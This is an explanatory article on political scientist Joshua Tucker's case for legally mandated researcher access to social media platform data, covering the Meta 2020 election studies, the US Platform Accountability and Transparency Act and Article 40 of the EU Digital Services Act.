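# Joshua A. Tucker's case for giving independent researchers access to platform and AI company data

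## The case for outside access, and what voluntary cooperation delivered (2018 to 2024)

Joshua A. Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, co-directs the Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), which studies how online platforms affect politics. Since 2020 he has argued that the law should require large social media companies to let outside researchers study their data, and he now argues the same for AI companies. He first made the case at length with Nathaniel Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, in the last chapter of *Social Media and Democracy* (2020), which the two edited. The book surveys what scholars then knew about misinformation, hate speech, political advertising and related subjects, and the last chapter explains why that knowledge was limited.

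Researchers who study politics long relied on election returns and census tables, which governments produce, or on surveys they ran themselves. But the records of what people post, read and share online belong to the companies whose influence researchers want to measure, which makes those records difficult to get. A company can let outside software request some of them through an application programming interface (API), on terms the company sets. Without the company's help, researchers can use scraping, the automated collection of what a website shows its visitors, or data donation, in which users agree to hand over their own records. Exposure data, which record what a platform showed its users rather than what people posted, are the hardest to get because outsiders cannot see other people's feeds.

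### The argument of the 2020 chapter

Persily and Tucker begin *Conclusion* by describing how access to data distorted research in their own field. Most of the studies that their book reviews used Twitter data because Twitter shared data more readily than Facebook did, though scholars had never agreed that Twitter was the most consequential platform for politics. The influential work on Facebook came mostly from the company's own staff, or from academics with special arrangements that often required its approval before publication. Even with Twitter data, researchers could count bad posts but often could not tell what share of people's feeds those posts made up.

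Companies had also grown more guarded. In 2014 a Cambridge University researcher, acting in a private capacity, put a psychological questionnaire on Facebook. People who took it agreed to share data about themselves and their friends, but the friends had not consented. The researcher passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's campaign and ended up with some data on at least 50 million users. The US Federal Trade Commission later fined Facebook $5 billion, and platforms cut back or closed the APIs that academics had used. Persily and Tucker call the affair an academic scandal as well as a corporate one. That is a fair concession, because the affair remains the best single argument for keeping researchers out.

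Privacy law also discouraged companies from sharing data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an exception for research, but member states applied it differently, and it was unclear how thoroughly a company had to anonymize a rich dataset before sharing it. Company lawyers interpreted the rules cautiously. Persily and Tucker add that platforms sometimes used the regulation as a pretext for withholding data, though they give no evidence of how often this happened.

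Persily and Tucker argue that company employees already analyze user data every day, even when outsiders have no access, so the question is whether the companies should have a monopoly on choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publish. If a firm releases a study that flatters its product, outsiders cannot know whether it withheld fifty others with worse results. Persily and Tucker compare this to letting tobacco companies vet research on smoking. The argument works against anyone who thinks secrecy leaves user data unexamined. It is weaker against a critic who accepts internal analysis as part of running the service but objects to each additional person seeing the data, and Persily and Tucker grant that wider sharing puts privacy at more risk unless safeguards come with it.

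Persily and Tucker disagree most sharply with privacy advocates about consent. Some advocates hold that researchers should see only what users made public or expressly donated. Persily and Tucker compare platform data to administrative data, which an institution creates for one purpose and scholars analyze for another. Researchers study election returns without asking each voter's permission, and they can use medical records, which are at least as sensitive as a Facebook feed, under controls. Persily and Tucker admit that the comparison is imperfect because posts, unlike voter rolls, contain people's thoughts.

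They give the example of early studies suggesting that older Americans consume and forward a disproportionate share of disinformation. To confirm this, researchers have to compare what different age groups see. They cannot do so by scraping, because many users do not show their age publicly, and people who volunteer their data may differ from those who refuse in ways that affect the result. A strict consent rule would therefore leave the question permanently unresolved. The example is persuasive, but it only supports access to totals by age group, which the company could calculate and hand over itself. Whether outsiders also need the underlying records depends on how far they can trust the company's calculation.

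Persily and Tucker see three routes to better data. Researchers can work with the companies, work around them (through donated data, surveys, or studies that pay people to leave a platform for a while), or ask governments to require access. They recommend pursuing all three at once. Tucker told Siriwardane (2021), in *Why We Desperately Need More Research on Social Media's Effects on Democracy*, that researchers should work with a company only if it has no right to refuse publication. Under the chapter's plan for the third route, governments would vet researchers, record their work in secure facilities, check papers for privacy leaks and punish anyone who tried to re-identify users. Companies would be required to supply data under these rules and would have legal immunity for doing so.

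The chapter also asks academics to disclose platform funding, consulting and data partnerships in every relevant paper, which many have not done. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) takes its title from the main finding of a preprint by Cailin O'Connor, Joseph Bak-Coleman and others, who examined articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals.

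### Social Science One

The first large test of cooperation was already under way when the chapter came out, and both authors were involved. Persily and the Harvard political scientist Gary King co-chaired Social Science One, an academic body that aimed to make Facebook's data available to scholars generally. Tucker chaired its advisory committee on disinformation and election integrity. Foundations paid for Social Science One so that Facebook would not, and in July 2018 it invited proposals for research on one dataset.

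Facebook took almost twenty months to produce something close to what it had promised, about ten times as long as planned. Persily and Tucker describe the result as a table of almost 38 million web links, with counts of the kinds of people who saw and engaged with each. To protect privacy, Facebook added statistical noise and left out any link that users had publicly shared fewer than about 100 times. This was supposed to be the easy dataset to release, since it held nothing about individuals. The delay is decent evidence that goodwill among a company's leaders is not enough. It is weaker evidence for a legal mandate, because a mandate would not have removed the engineering and privacy work that Persily and Tucker themselves blame for much of the delay.

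### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study

In 2020 researchers inside Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) proposed a more ambitious joint study of the platforms' effect on that year's US election. King and Persily recommended Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Tucker to lead the outside team, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes*. Tucker and Stroud chose 15 more researchers.

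CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) sets out the study's terms. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. It could not censor findings, and academic lead authors had the final say over the text. The academics took no pay from Meta for the project. Tucker has disclosed other ties to Meta: direct research funding, an honorarium or fee for an event or outside expertise, and attendance at a company event with food, travel or lodging covered. He also attended such an event at the expense of a related company.

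Three experiments published in July 2023 changed what consenting users saw for three months around the election and surveyed them before and after. In one of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For a random half, the feed ranked content lower if it came from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning. Such content made up 36.2 percent of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. The team found no measurable change on eight preregistered measures of attitude, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

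A second experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Participants spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8 percent (from a base of 2.6 percent of the feed), while uncivil posts fell by 43 percent. The third experiment removed reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about current events. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarization. A later experiment from the project (summarized in Iyer 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*) paid people to leave a platform for the six weeks before the election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and again found no significant effect on polarization.

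These null results are informative but limited in scope. Nyhan and colleagues point out that a three-month study cannot measure the effect of years of use, and that reducing like-minded content might do less than increasing it would. The volunteers were also unusual, as one would expect from the 2020 chapter. Iyer reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation to the reshares study and that 193,880 of them, or 1.3 percent, consented. Participants who kept the ordinary feed spent 73 percent more time on the platform than the average monthly user. The researchers reweighted their samples to correct for such differences, but reweighting can correct only for measured traits.

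The project's other achievement was research that used data only Meta could supply and did not depend on volunteers. One paper used totals covering 208 million American adults to show that conservative and liberal audiences for political news on Facebook overlapped little, and that conservatives made up most of the audience for 97 percent of the political news links that fact-checkers had rated false. Another, from December 2024, traced how posts spread and found that older users generated the larger cascades of misinformation. That result comes close to addressing the question about age that Persily and Tucker had said could never be answered with data from consenting users.

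Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who spent more than 500 hours as the project's official observer, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and not a model for others. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) gives his reasons. Meta paid for the study, and the academics never held the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. Meta refused to let them invent new features to test. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and was told no, but after *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked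 that network data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

Meta's researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects and suggested finishing those first. Experiments are also quicker to analyze and easier to place in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. As a result, the project's first published findings were mostly null. When Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers appeared, Tucker and Stroud objected strongly and the company waited. Wagner thought the statement, which played down the platforms' part in polarization, went beyond the findings.

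If independence means that a company neither employs nor selects the researchers and cannot block their findings, the project met the conditions on employment and findings but did less well on selection. Meta approached the two leaders after its existing partners recommended them, and Wagner noted that critics could call the wider team pre-vetted for the same reason.

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) identified a more damaging problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the Facebook feed during the experiments, many of them to suppress false claims of voter fraud, and the chronological-feed paper had not reported them. Its control group was supposed to represent the normal algorithm, but for part of the study that group saw a feed altered by the emergency changes. Bagchi and colleagues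 estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent in that period. The original paper had found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Taken at face value, a 24 percent correction would shrink that gap to roughly 22 percent. This figure is very rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, the drop covers only the weeks after election day, and a surge of election rumors could have hidden part of the algorithm's effect, but the correction is still too large to ignore. The finding on attitudes still holds, but only as a comparison between a chronological feed and a feed that Meta had temporarily cleaned up.

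*Science* ran an editorial on the point, and Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions. The 2023 paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat covers the logic of the objection but doesn't mention that the system changed midway. The project's own December 2024 paper then supported the critics' premise by finding that views of large misinformation cascades dropped to near zero in the two weeks before the vote, around the time the measures began.

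In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the study's authors, rejected the charge that they had given Meta control over how variables were coded, but agreed that companies have too much power over access. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al.*, on industry control and conflicts of interest, that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and they raised the break-glass measures again. The record partly supports both sides. Nyhan and colleagues did use an internal Facebook classifier to label people liberal or conservative, but they also compared its output with participants' own descriptions of their politics, registered their analysis in advance, and placed de-identified data in a University of Michigan archive where other academics can apply to use them.

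Bagchi and colleagues made their discovery using the Facebook links dataset from Social Science One, the first partnership. Although the dataset was slow to arrive and noisy, it let outsiders check the second partnership through a study in which Meta had no part. The researchers reported that Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022.

### Twitter closes, and TikTok as a worked example

Twitter had been the exception to most of this. Its API gave academics generous access, and much of the field's evidence came through it. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and laid off about half the staff within days. On November 9 Tucker warned, in The Hill's *Musk's Twitter Shake-Up Could Deliver a Critical Blow to Social Media Research*, that without a legal mandate for data access the public might never learn what the changes did to society. Early the next year Twitter announced the end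 of free API access. By May, The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) described researchers' struggle to replace that access. Tucker's warning held up well, since the field lost its main source of data when one owner changed the policy.

TikTok opened an API for researchers in February 2023, just as Twitter was closing its own. In *The Problem with TikTok's New Researcher API is Not TikTok*, published in Tech Policy Press, CSMaP researchers listed TikTok's conditions. Users of the API had to refresh the data every fifteen days, share them with no one, and send papers to TikTok thirty days before publication. YouTube had similar rules, and Twitter's academic API had also required regular refreshing. The CSMaP researchers objected to companies setting such terms at all and wanted a third party to stand between platforms and researchers.

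*The case for open data access to aid tech regulation*, published by Brookings in December 2024, uses TikTok as an example. Tucker was a co-author; Sarah Graham and Lama Mohammed wrote the first draft. Congress had passed a law that year to force TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app, partly for fear of foreign propaganda. The co-authors found almost no rigorous research on whether that fear was justified, and asked how an outsider might find out how much foreign influence content the app carried.

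The API allowed 1,000 requests a day, and it was unclear whether it returned the most popular posts or some other selection. Researchers had to search for a known hashtag, user or phrase, which made it hard to find a conspiracy theory that nobody had named yet. They had to submit a detailed plan before seeing what the data looked like and delete everything when the project ended, which meant no one could check the work later. An outside audit had also found significant discrepancies between the API's output and what was on the app.

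Data donation can show whether particular people saw such content. A TikTok user's file, for example, includes a full viewing history. To get it, the user had to tap through five screens, wait several days, and download the file within four days of its being ready, without a push notification. Some files seemed to have gaps. Researchers who recruit thousands of people for this have to pay them and guide them through each step. People with weaker digital skills are the most likely to drop out, which again leaves researchers with unrepresentative volunteers.

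Scraping could in principle supply the large sample that the other two methods lack. But it exposes researchers to legal and ethical trouble, someone has to keep rebuilding the software, and the data don't show what appeared in anyone's feed.

Outside researchers can answer some narrower questions. Tucker's list of published articles, *Commentary*, includes one from February 2026 on whether TikTok censored users after its US restructuring. The article found no evidence consistent with the allegation and attributed a drop in posting to a technical outage. Such work tests a specific claim about one episode, whereas the Brookings co-authors wanted to know what appeared across the whole platform over time.

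They looked to government for that, citing Article 40 of Europe's Digital Services Act and a pending US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. They also pointed to medicine, where federal rules already require sponsors to post clinical trial results on a public website and the National Institutes of Health releases sensitive patient data in tiers by risk. One of their proposals needed no legislation. TikTok could shorten the process for requesting a personal file and send the file to the user outside the app, where it would not expire.

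## The proposal for a federal mandate in the United States (2021 to 2026)

In the autumn of 2021, The Wall Street Journal published a series of reports based on internal Facebook research about misinformation, political polarization and the mental health of teenagers. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied the documents. Until then, advocates of a legal mandate had mostly pointed to what outsiders could not find out. The documents showed that Facebook had studied some of the same questions without making its findings public.

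On October 5, the day Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee, Tucker and Jonathan Nagler, a fellow co-director of CSMaP, responded in The Daily News with *Facebook, Open Your Data Trove* (2021). They asked the government to make platforms open more data to researchers, and argued that data often contradict popular belief. Fewer than 9 percent of Americans shared links to fake news sites on Facebook during the 2016 campaign, and people over 65 were the most likely to do so, although many people believed at the time that fake news was everywhere and that naive young people spread it. A Northeastern University team found that 1 percent of Twitter users saw 80 percent of the fake news there. These examples show why data matter, but they are awkward evidence for a mandate because researchers produced both findings without one.

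Persily and Tucker made a fuller case that December in Brookings' *How to fix social media?* They feared that Congress would regulate based on whatever fragments the leak contained. They argued that a federal law should empower an agency to make large platforms share data with outside researchers whom the company did not select, and that this data should be comparable to what the platforms' own staff use. The agency, perhaps with help from the National Science Foundation, would vet the researchers and their projects. The data would stay at the company, under detailed rules for access and publication. They left many questions open, including whether journalists could apply, whether the law should cover Amazon or Apple, and whether a platform that refused should lose its immunity under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

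They also claimed that access would change how companies behave before anyone published a result, because a platform that knows outsiders can examine its algorithms and moderation will act more carefully. They expected companies to release more of their internal research too, once secrecy no longer protected them. Both effects are plausible, but the article has no evidence for either. A company that expects outsiders to read its records may instead keep fewer of them or stop studying some questions, and a law that compels platforms to share what they hold does little to prevent that.

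### From Persily's draft to the senators' bill

The Brookings article pointed to a draft law by Persily, the Platform Transparency and Accountability Act. Persily limited it to academics, partly because a university is easy to define in law and already has a board that reviews research on human subjects. Hendrix (2021) reported in *Document* that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republican senator Rob Portman announced a bill with a similar name, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), on December 9, 2021. Tucker supported the idea and co-wrote the argument for it, but neither the draft nor the bill was his.

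Coons chaired a hearing on the subject in May 2022. CSMaP's co-directors sent the subcommittee a letter, *The Social Media Data We Need to Answer Key Research Questions*, that set out what they wanted to study and which data they would need. Persily (2022), in *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily*, said researchers have to know who saw or engaged with what, when, and why. "Who" means large groups defined by age, sex, race or region, and Persily thought that anyone who tried to study individual accounts should face criminal punishment. "Why" means, for instance, whether an algorithm recommended a post or the user went looking for it. Persily noted that most academic work so far suggested people more often seek out bad content than have it pushed on them, which is closer to the companies' view than to their critics'.

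### One project under the 2023 bill

Suppose a team at an American university wants to know whether a large video platform showed false election claims to older users more often than to younger ones, and whether searches or recommendations led users to those claims. Under the 2023 text of the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, the team would first need its institutional review board, the university committee that judges the ethics of research on people, to approve the project or confirm that it needed no review.

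The team would then apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American academic science. NSF would judge the proposal's merit. The project would have to serve the public interest, have no commercial purpose and concern activity on a platform. NSF would also decide, in consultation with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which data the team could have. The data would have to be necessary and proportionate to the project, feasible to supply without undue burden, and unavailable elsewhere. For this project, the data might be view counts for each video, split by age group and by how viewers found it. The bill would require platforms to disclose descriptions of their main datasets, so the team, unlike applicants to TikTok's API, would have some idea of what to ask for.

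The FTC would review the application for privacy and security risks and set safeguards to match. It could require encryption, a format that hides people's identities, or logs of everything the researchers typed. The platform and the team could comment, and the team would have to show that it could comply. Persily and Tucker had wanted data to stay at the company, but the bill only requires the FTC to consider whether the platform should provide a secure room or virtual workspace, so some data could leave. The FTC could also order the team to delete the data afterward, as TikTok does, but it would have to let the team keep enough for others to recreate the study.

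The platform could appeal to both agencies on the grounds that it could not supply the data, that doing so would seriously endanger security or privacy, or that the safeguards were too weak. Disliking the research question was not a ground for appeal. No one, including a rejected researcher or an unwilling company, could challenge in court the agencies' decision on whether a project qualified.

Once the project had approval, the platform would have to give the team the data. It could cut off the team's access only if it reasonably believed that the researchers were breaking the safeguards, and the FTC would then review that decision. Before publication, the FTC would check the paper for personal information and trade secrets. If the platform withheld data, the team or its university could ask a federal court to order their release or ask the FTC to act. A platform that complied would be immune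 from lawsuits over the release. Researchers who broke the safeguards, even through negligence, could face civil and criminal penalties.

This procedure meets two of the conditions for independence, since the company neither picks the researchers nor has a say over their findings. Applicants do not have to disclose whether they take money from platforms, though NSF could add that to its criteria. The larger weakness is that the bill sets no deadline for reviewing an application, hearing an appeal or clearing a paper, although it gives the agencies a year to set up the program. Facebook was slow with Social Science One even though it had volunteered, and a company that wanted to stall could do so at several stages.

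The bill would also not have produced the 2020 election experiments. It would require platforms to share data they have, but not to alter anyone's feed for a study. Researchers who want to run experiments inside a platform would still need the company's cooperation.

### Which companies and data, and what the public would get

The 2023 bill defines a platform as a service where people can register to create, share and view user-generated content. The service must exist primarily for users to interact with that content and for the company to show them ads, and it must have had at least 50 million unique monthly users in the United States for most of the past year. This definition excludes Amazon's store, for example, regardless of its size. Researchers could not obtain private messages, biometric information such as fingerprints and voiceprints, or precise locations. Excluding private messages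 is easy to defend, but it would prevent researchers from using this data to study rumors that spread through them.

Only researchers at US universities and nonprofits could apply, so researchers based in other countries would need an American partner. Persily (2021) had told senators that the harms of social media were probably much worse in those countries, because companies direct a disproportionate share of their protective work at the United States.

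Much of the bill has nothing to do with approved projects. It would have the FTC write rules that make platforms publish several kinds of information for everyone:

- a searchable collection of widely seen public posts (a post would need at least 10,000 viewers to count) and of posts from major accounts, with data on how far each one spread
- representative samples of public content, including one weighted by how often people saw each item
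- an ad library that names who paid, describes the targeting and keeps each ad for a year after it last ran
- reports at least twice a year on what ranking algorithms take in and what they aim for, including the measures a company uses to judge its products or set executives' pay
- statistics on posts that broke the rules and how many people saw them

The weighted sample may be the most useful item on the list, because it would let researchers estimate what share of the public content people see is false or hateful. They could also use it to answer much of the question about foreign influence on TikTok without applying to NSF. It could not show which groups saw which content, so the imagined team would still need its approved project.

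The bill's safe harbor would shield academics and journalists from legal liability when they scrape data, collect data that users donate with explicit consent, or use accounts created for a study. To qualify, they would have to inform the public about a matter of public concern, protect users' privacy, avoid misleading users and not materially burden the platform's systems. Information behind a login could still count as public.

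The provision responds to a dispute at Tucker's university. The NYU Ad Observatory research project gave volunteers a browser plug-in that recorded the political and other ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, citing its privacy settlement with the FTC. In an unusual step, the FTC then said the settlement did not require this. Persily used the case to argue that researchers avoid some projects for fear of prosecution under the federal computer crime law.

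Under the safe harbor, Facebook could not have sued the NYU team, but it might still have locked them out. In its summary of the early draft, Senator Chris Coons's office said that platforms could still block scraping by technical means, including by shutting down accounts. The 2023 text drops that sentence but does not forbid the practice.

### How the bill changed

The senators had already made the main changes to the bill's coverage when they first formally introduced it in December 2022 as the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate, 2022). They weakened its sanctions in 2023.

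| | Early draft | December 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users a platform must have | 25 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Who may apply | University researchers | University and nonprofit researchers | University and nonprofit researchers |
| Review before publication | FTC and platform; platform may object | FTC only | FTC only |
| Loss of Section 230 immunity for withholding data | Yes, in some cases | Yes, in some cases | No |
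| Separate fine of up to $10,000 per violation | Yes | Yes | No |

The change to prepublication review mattered most for researchers' independence. Under the early draft, a platform could object that a paper exposed confidential business information, wait while the researchers revised it, and appeal to a federal court if its objection was rejected. Companies could have used this process to delay embarrassing findings, if not block them.

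The loss of the Section 230 provision probably made little difference. Under the 2022 bill, a platform lost its immunity only if its failure to share data had directly and substantially contributed to the harm in a particular lawsuit, and users would probably seldom have been able to prove that. The 2023 bill still treats withholding data as an unfair or deceptive practice and applies the FTC's ordinary penalties.

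Coons and Republican Bill Cassidy introduced the current version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025, S. 3292), on December 1, 2025. They announced it on January 7, 2026, in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency*, with endorsements from groups including the American Psychological Association, Mozilla and Common Sense Media. The bill tracker PolicyRisk's summary, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, lists a third sponsor, Republican David McCormick, who joined the next day.

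The summaries of S. 3292 match the 2023 text on most points. PolicyRisk reports the same 50 million threshold, eligible institutions, excluded data and bar on court review of approval decisions. *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a summary from another tracker, PolicySoup, describes the same division of work between NSF and the FTC and mentions prepublication review. Summaries like these can miss legally important changes in wording.

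The safe harbor seems to have changed. The 2023 version rules out any civil claim or criminal liability. PolicyRisk describes protection from lawsuits by platforms over the collection of publicly available information, with exceptions for genetic and biometric data, obscene images, and intimate images that the collector knows to be nonconsensual. In 2025, Coons drafted a U.S. Senate amendment to a separate bill on child sexual exploitation. The amendment has the same exceptions and bars only claims by a platform or its owner. If S. 3292 follows that model, a user whose posts a researcher collected could still sue. This concession to privacy would leave researchers with more risk than the 2023 bill did.

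As of August 2026, the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee with no vote scheduled, according to Modern Action, a website that helps people write to Congress. The last recorded action was its referral there on the day Coons introduced it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Objections to a mandate

The constitutional objection is that a law forcing platforms to disclose how they select and remove posts compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Part of the 2022 hearing was about how to avoid this problem, according to Platformer's *How platform researchers convinced the Senate*. In 2024, the Supreme Court considered a related issue in Moody v. NetChoice, a pair of cases about Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts and required them to explain individual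 removals. The court sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid, but the majority treated choosing and arranging posts in a feed as expression that the First Amendment protects.

PATA would not tell platforms what to carry, so it avoids the main problem with those state laws. Its disclosure rules are more vulnerable to legal challenge. Courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services if the burden is not excessive. View counts and the names of advertisers fit that rule well. A report on how much content broke a company's hate speech policy fits less well, because the company has to characterize its own editorial judgments. Supporters could also weaken their legal position by arguing that disclosure would change how platforms behave. Persily told senators that platforms under scrutiny would "inevitably change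 their policies," and a lawyer for the platforms could quote that as proof that the law aims to influence protected editorial choices. Supporters would be safer in court defending access as a source of knowledge than as a way to pressure companies.

Privacy objections have already slowed one such effort. Within weeks of Social Science One's launch, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to American and European regulators that the project inherently violated users' privacy. Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute also raised privacy at the 2022 hearing, in *Privacy and Other Challenges for Mandated Internet Platform Disclosure*. To protect privacy, PATA excludes some data, requires safeguards for each project, bans attempts to re-identify people, and bars government bodies from seeking the data from researchers. These are serious protections, and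 Facebook had nothing comparable for the data that reached Cambridge Analytica. But users would get only a notice that the platform must share their information. In line with the 2020 chapter's position on consent, the bill gives them no right to opt out, so anyone who thinks consent is essential will reject it however good its security is.

The bill protects trade secrets in public reports and in prepublication review but does not define them. A finding that a ranking formula gives heavy weight to angry comments could be both a matter of public concern and a trade secret, and the FTC would have to decide which consideration takes priority.

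The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, has argued for voluntary sharing instead. A milder objection is that a mandate could hurt competition, since small companies could struggle with duties that Meta can meet. Persily shared this concern and wanted the law to cover only the largest platforms. *Statement of Daphne Keller*, by a Stanford colleague, raises the same point. The record on voluntary sharing favors Tucker and Persily. In his own testimony, Persily named Twitter as a significant exception to the industry's secrecy, less than a year before the company reversed course. Companies that share data face legal risk, as well as embarrassment when the results are bad, and they gain little in return.

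But a mandate makes researchers depend on the government. The 2023 bill bars NSF and the FTC from rejecting an application because of the researcher's political affiliation, but not from rejecting one because they dislike its topic, and no court could review the decision. That risk looks larger now than it did in 2021. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Technology Researchers Challenge Trump Policy Threatening Deportation*, a new immigration policy exposes noncitizens who study social media platforms to visa denials, detention and deportation. The administration presents the policy as a defense against censorship, and a coalition of researchers has sued to overturn it. An administration that views the field this way could approve very few projects on misinformation without breaking PATA's rules.

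The parts of PATA that need no project approval are less vulnerable, because once the FTC had written the rules, a researcher could use the public samples or the safe harbor without submitting a topic to anyone. The Knight Institute, which has campaigned for a safe harbor since 2018, singled out the safe harbor when it praised the bill in *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*.

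The title of Tech Policy Press' *Agreement on transparency and researcher access but will it matter* raises the possibility that even good data will change nothing. In the Brookings article, Persily and Tucker call access one part of a transparency agenda, and transparency one part of regulation, and they argue that lawmakers need the evidence before they can choose sensible rules. That order is reasonable, but it assumes lawmakers will act on the evidence. Haugen's documents reached Congress in 2021 with a great deal of publicity, but five years later Congress has not passed even the bill that would let researchers check them.

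## Europe's access law and the call for similar laws elsewhere (2023 to 2026)

The European Union already has the kind of law Tucker wants from Congress, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which EU lawmakers passed in 2022. It puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, these companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. Article 40 gives outside researchers two rights to data for studying those risks.

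Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply to the company, and both academics and people at nonprofit organizations can qualify, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body. Paragraph 4 covers data that are not public, such as a record of what a platform recommended to each user. A national regulator approves researchers for this access, and they then count as vetted researchers. The company therefore still decides who gets the less sensitive data, and most of the known disputes have been about those data.

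### One request under the 2025 rules

Researchers could not use paragraph 4 until the Commission set out a procedure, which it did in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act. The act took effect on October 29, 2025. Suppose the American team from the PATA example now wants to know whether a video platform showed older users more false claims about a European election.

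The team can apply from a US university. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, researchers anywhere can in principle qualify if they meet the vetting criteria and their topic concerns the EU. The delegated act also provides for sending personal data outside the EU. PATA has stricter rules about location.

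US researchers would still face some extra difficulty. Researchers in the EU can apply through the regulator in their own country or the one in the platform's country, according to the *Researcher Survey Report* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. A US team can apply only through the regulator in the platform's country, which may also need more time to check a transfer of data abroad. Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers about Article 40 in 2025, and 13 percent of them were in the United States.

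Each member of the team would have to prove a link to a research organization, declare independence from commercial interests in the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The application would have to name the funders, explain why the data are necessary and proportionate, and describe how the team would protect them. The delegated act's examples of data the team could request include records of what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalized recommendations, and results of the company's own tests of new features.

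The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For Meta, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), that is Coimisiún na Meán. It has 80 working days to send the company a formal request for the data or tell the team why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.

In its *Feedback on the draft delegated act on data access for researchers* (2024), the technology industry association CCIA Europe asked that companies be able to comment on applicants and see their full applications. It also warned of misuse by researchers with malicious intent or from outside the EU. Under the final rules, companies receive a summary of the application and have no formal role in vetting.

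Under Article 40, the company has 15 days after receiving the request to ask for changes. It must argue either that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. Commercial concerns can justify tighter conditions but do not automatically justify a refusal.

A company that still objects has five working days to propose mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline, but if it accepts, mediation must begin within 20 working days of the proposal and last no more than 40. If the talks fail, the regulator's decision stands. If all these periods ran in full, the process would take nearly eight months, not counting extensions or a lawsuit. That is slow for research on an election, though PATA would set no deadlines for reviews and appeals.

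The regulator also decides whether the company sends the team a copy of the data or the team must analyze the data in a secure processing environment, without taking them away. The environment's operator must give each researcher a separate login, keep logs of access and supply enough computing power. The operator may be the company itself, but the company would then hold a record of what its critics had looked at, which is a good reason for regulators to prefer a third party.

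The company may not add its own rules on refreshing or deleting data, or restrict standard analysis tools, unless the regulator includes those limits in the request. Terms like those of TikTok's API would therefore need the regulator's approval. The company must also supply codebooks and other documentation, but the delegated act sets up no audit to check that the data are complete, which is a significant omission given the errors that outsiders found in TikTok's API.

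### What Tucker's center asked for

Tucker and his CSMaP colleagues commented on these rules twice. *Feedback on EU Article 40* (2023) came before the Commission published a draft, and *Feedback on the EU's Digital Services Act* (2024) responded to the October 2024 draft.

| CSMaP's request | What the final rules provide |
|---|---|
| A review of proposals free of company influence (2023) | Regulators decide, and companies can seek changes on two grounds |
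| Peer review by outside experts (2023) | Regulators may consult independent experts but do not have to |
| Up to 60 working days for unusually complex applications (2024) | 80 working days for every application, with extensions |
| Detailed inventories of each company's data in a standard format (2023 and 2024) | Companies must publish and update data catalogues, but in no standard format, and the catalogues may be incomplete |
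| Benchmarks for "necessary" and "proportionate" requests (2024) | None |
| Clear standards for secure access (2024) | Some requirements for secure environments; otherwise regulators decide case by case |
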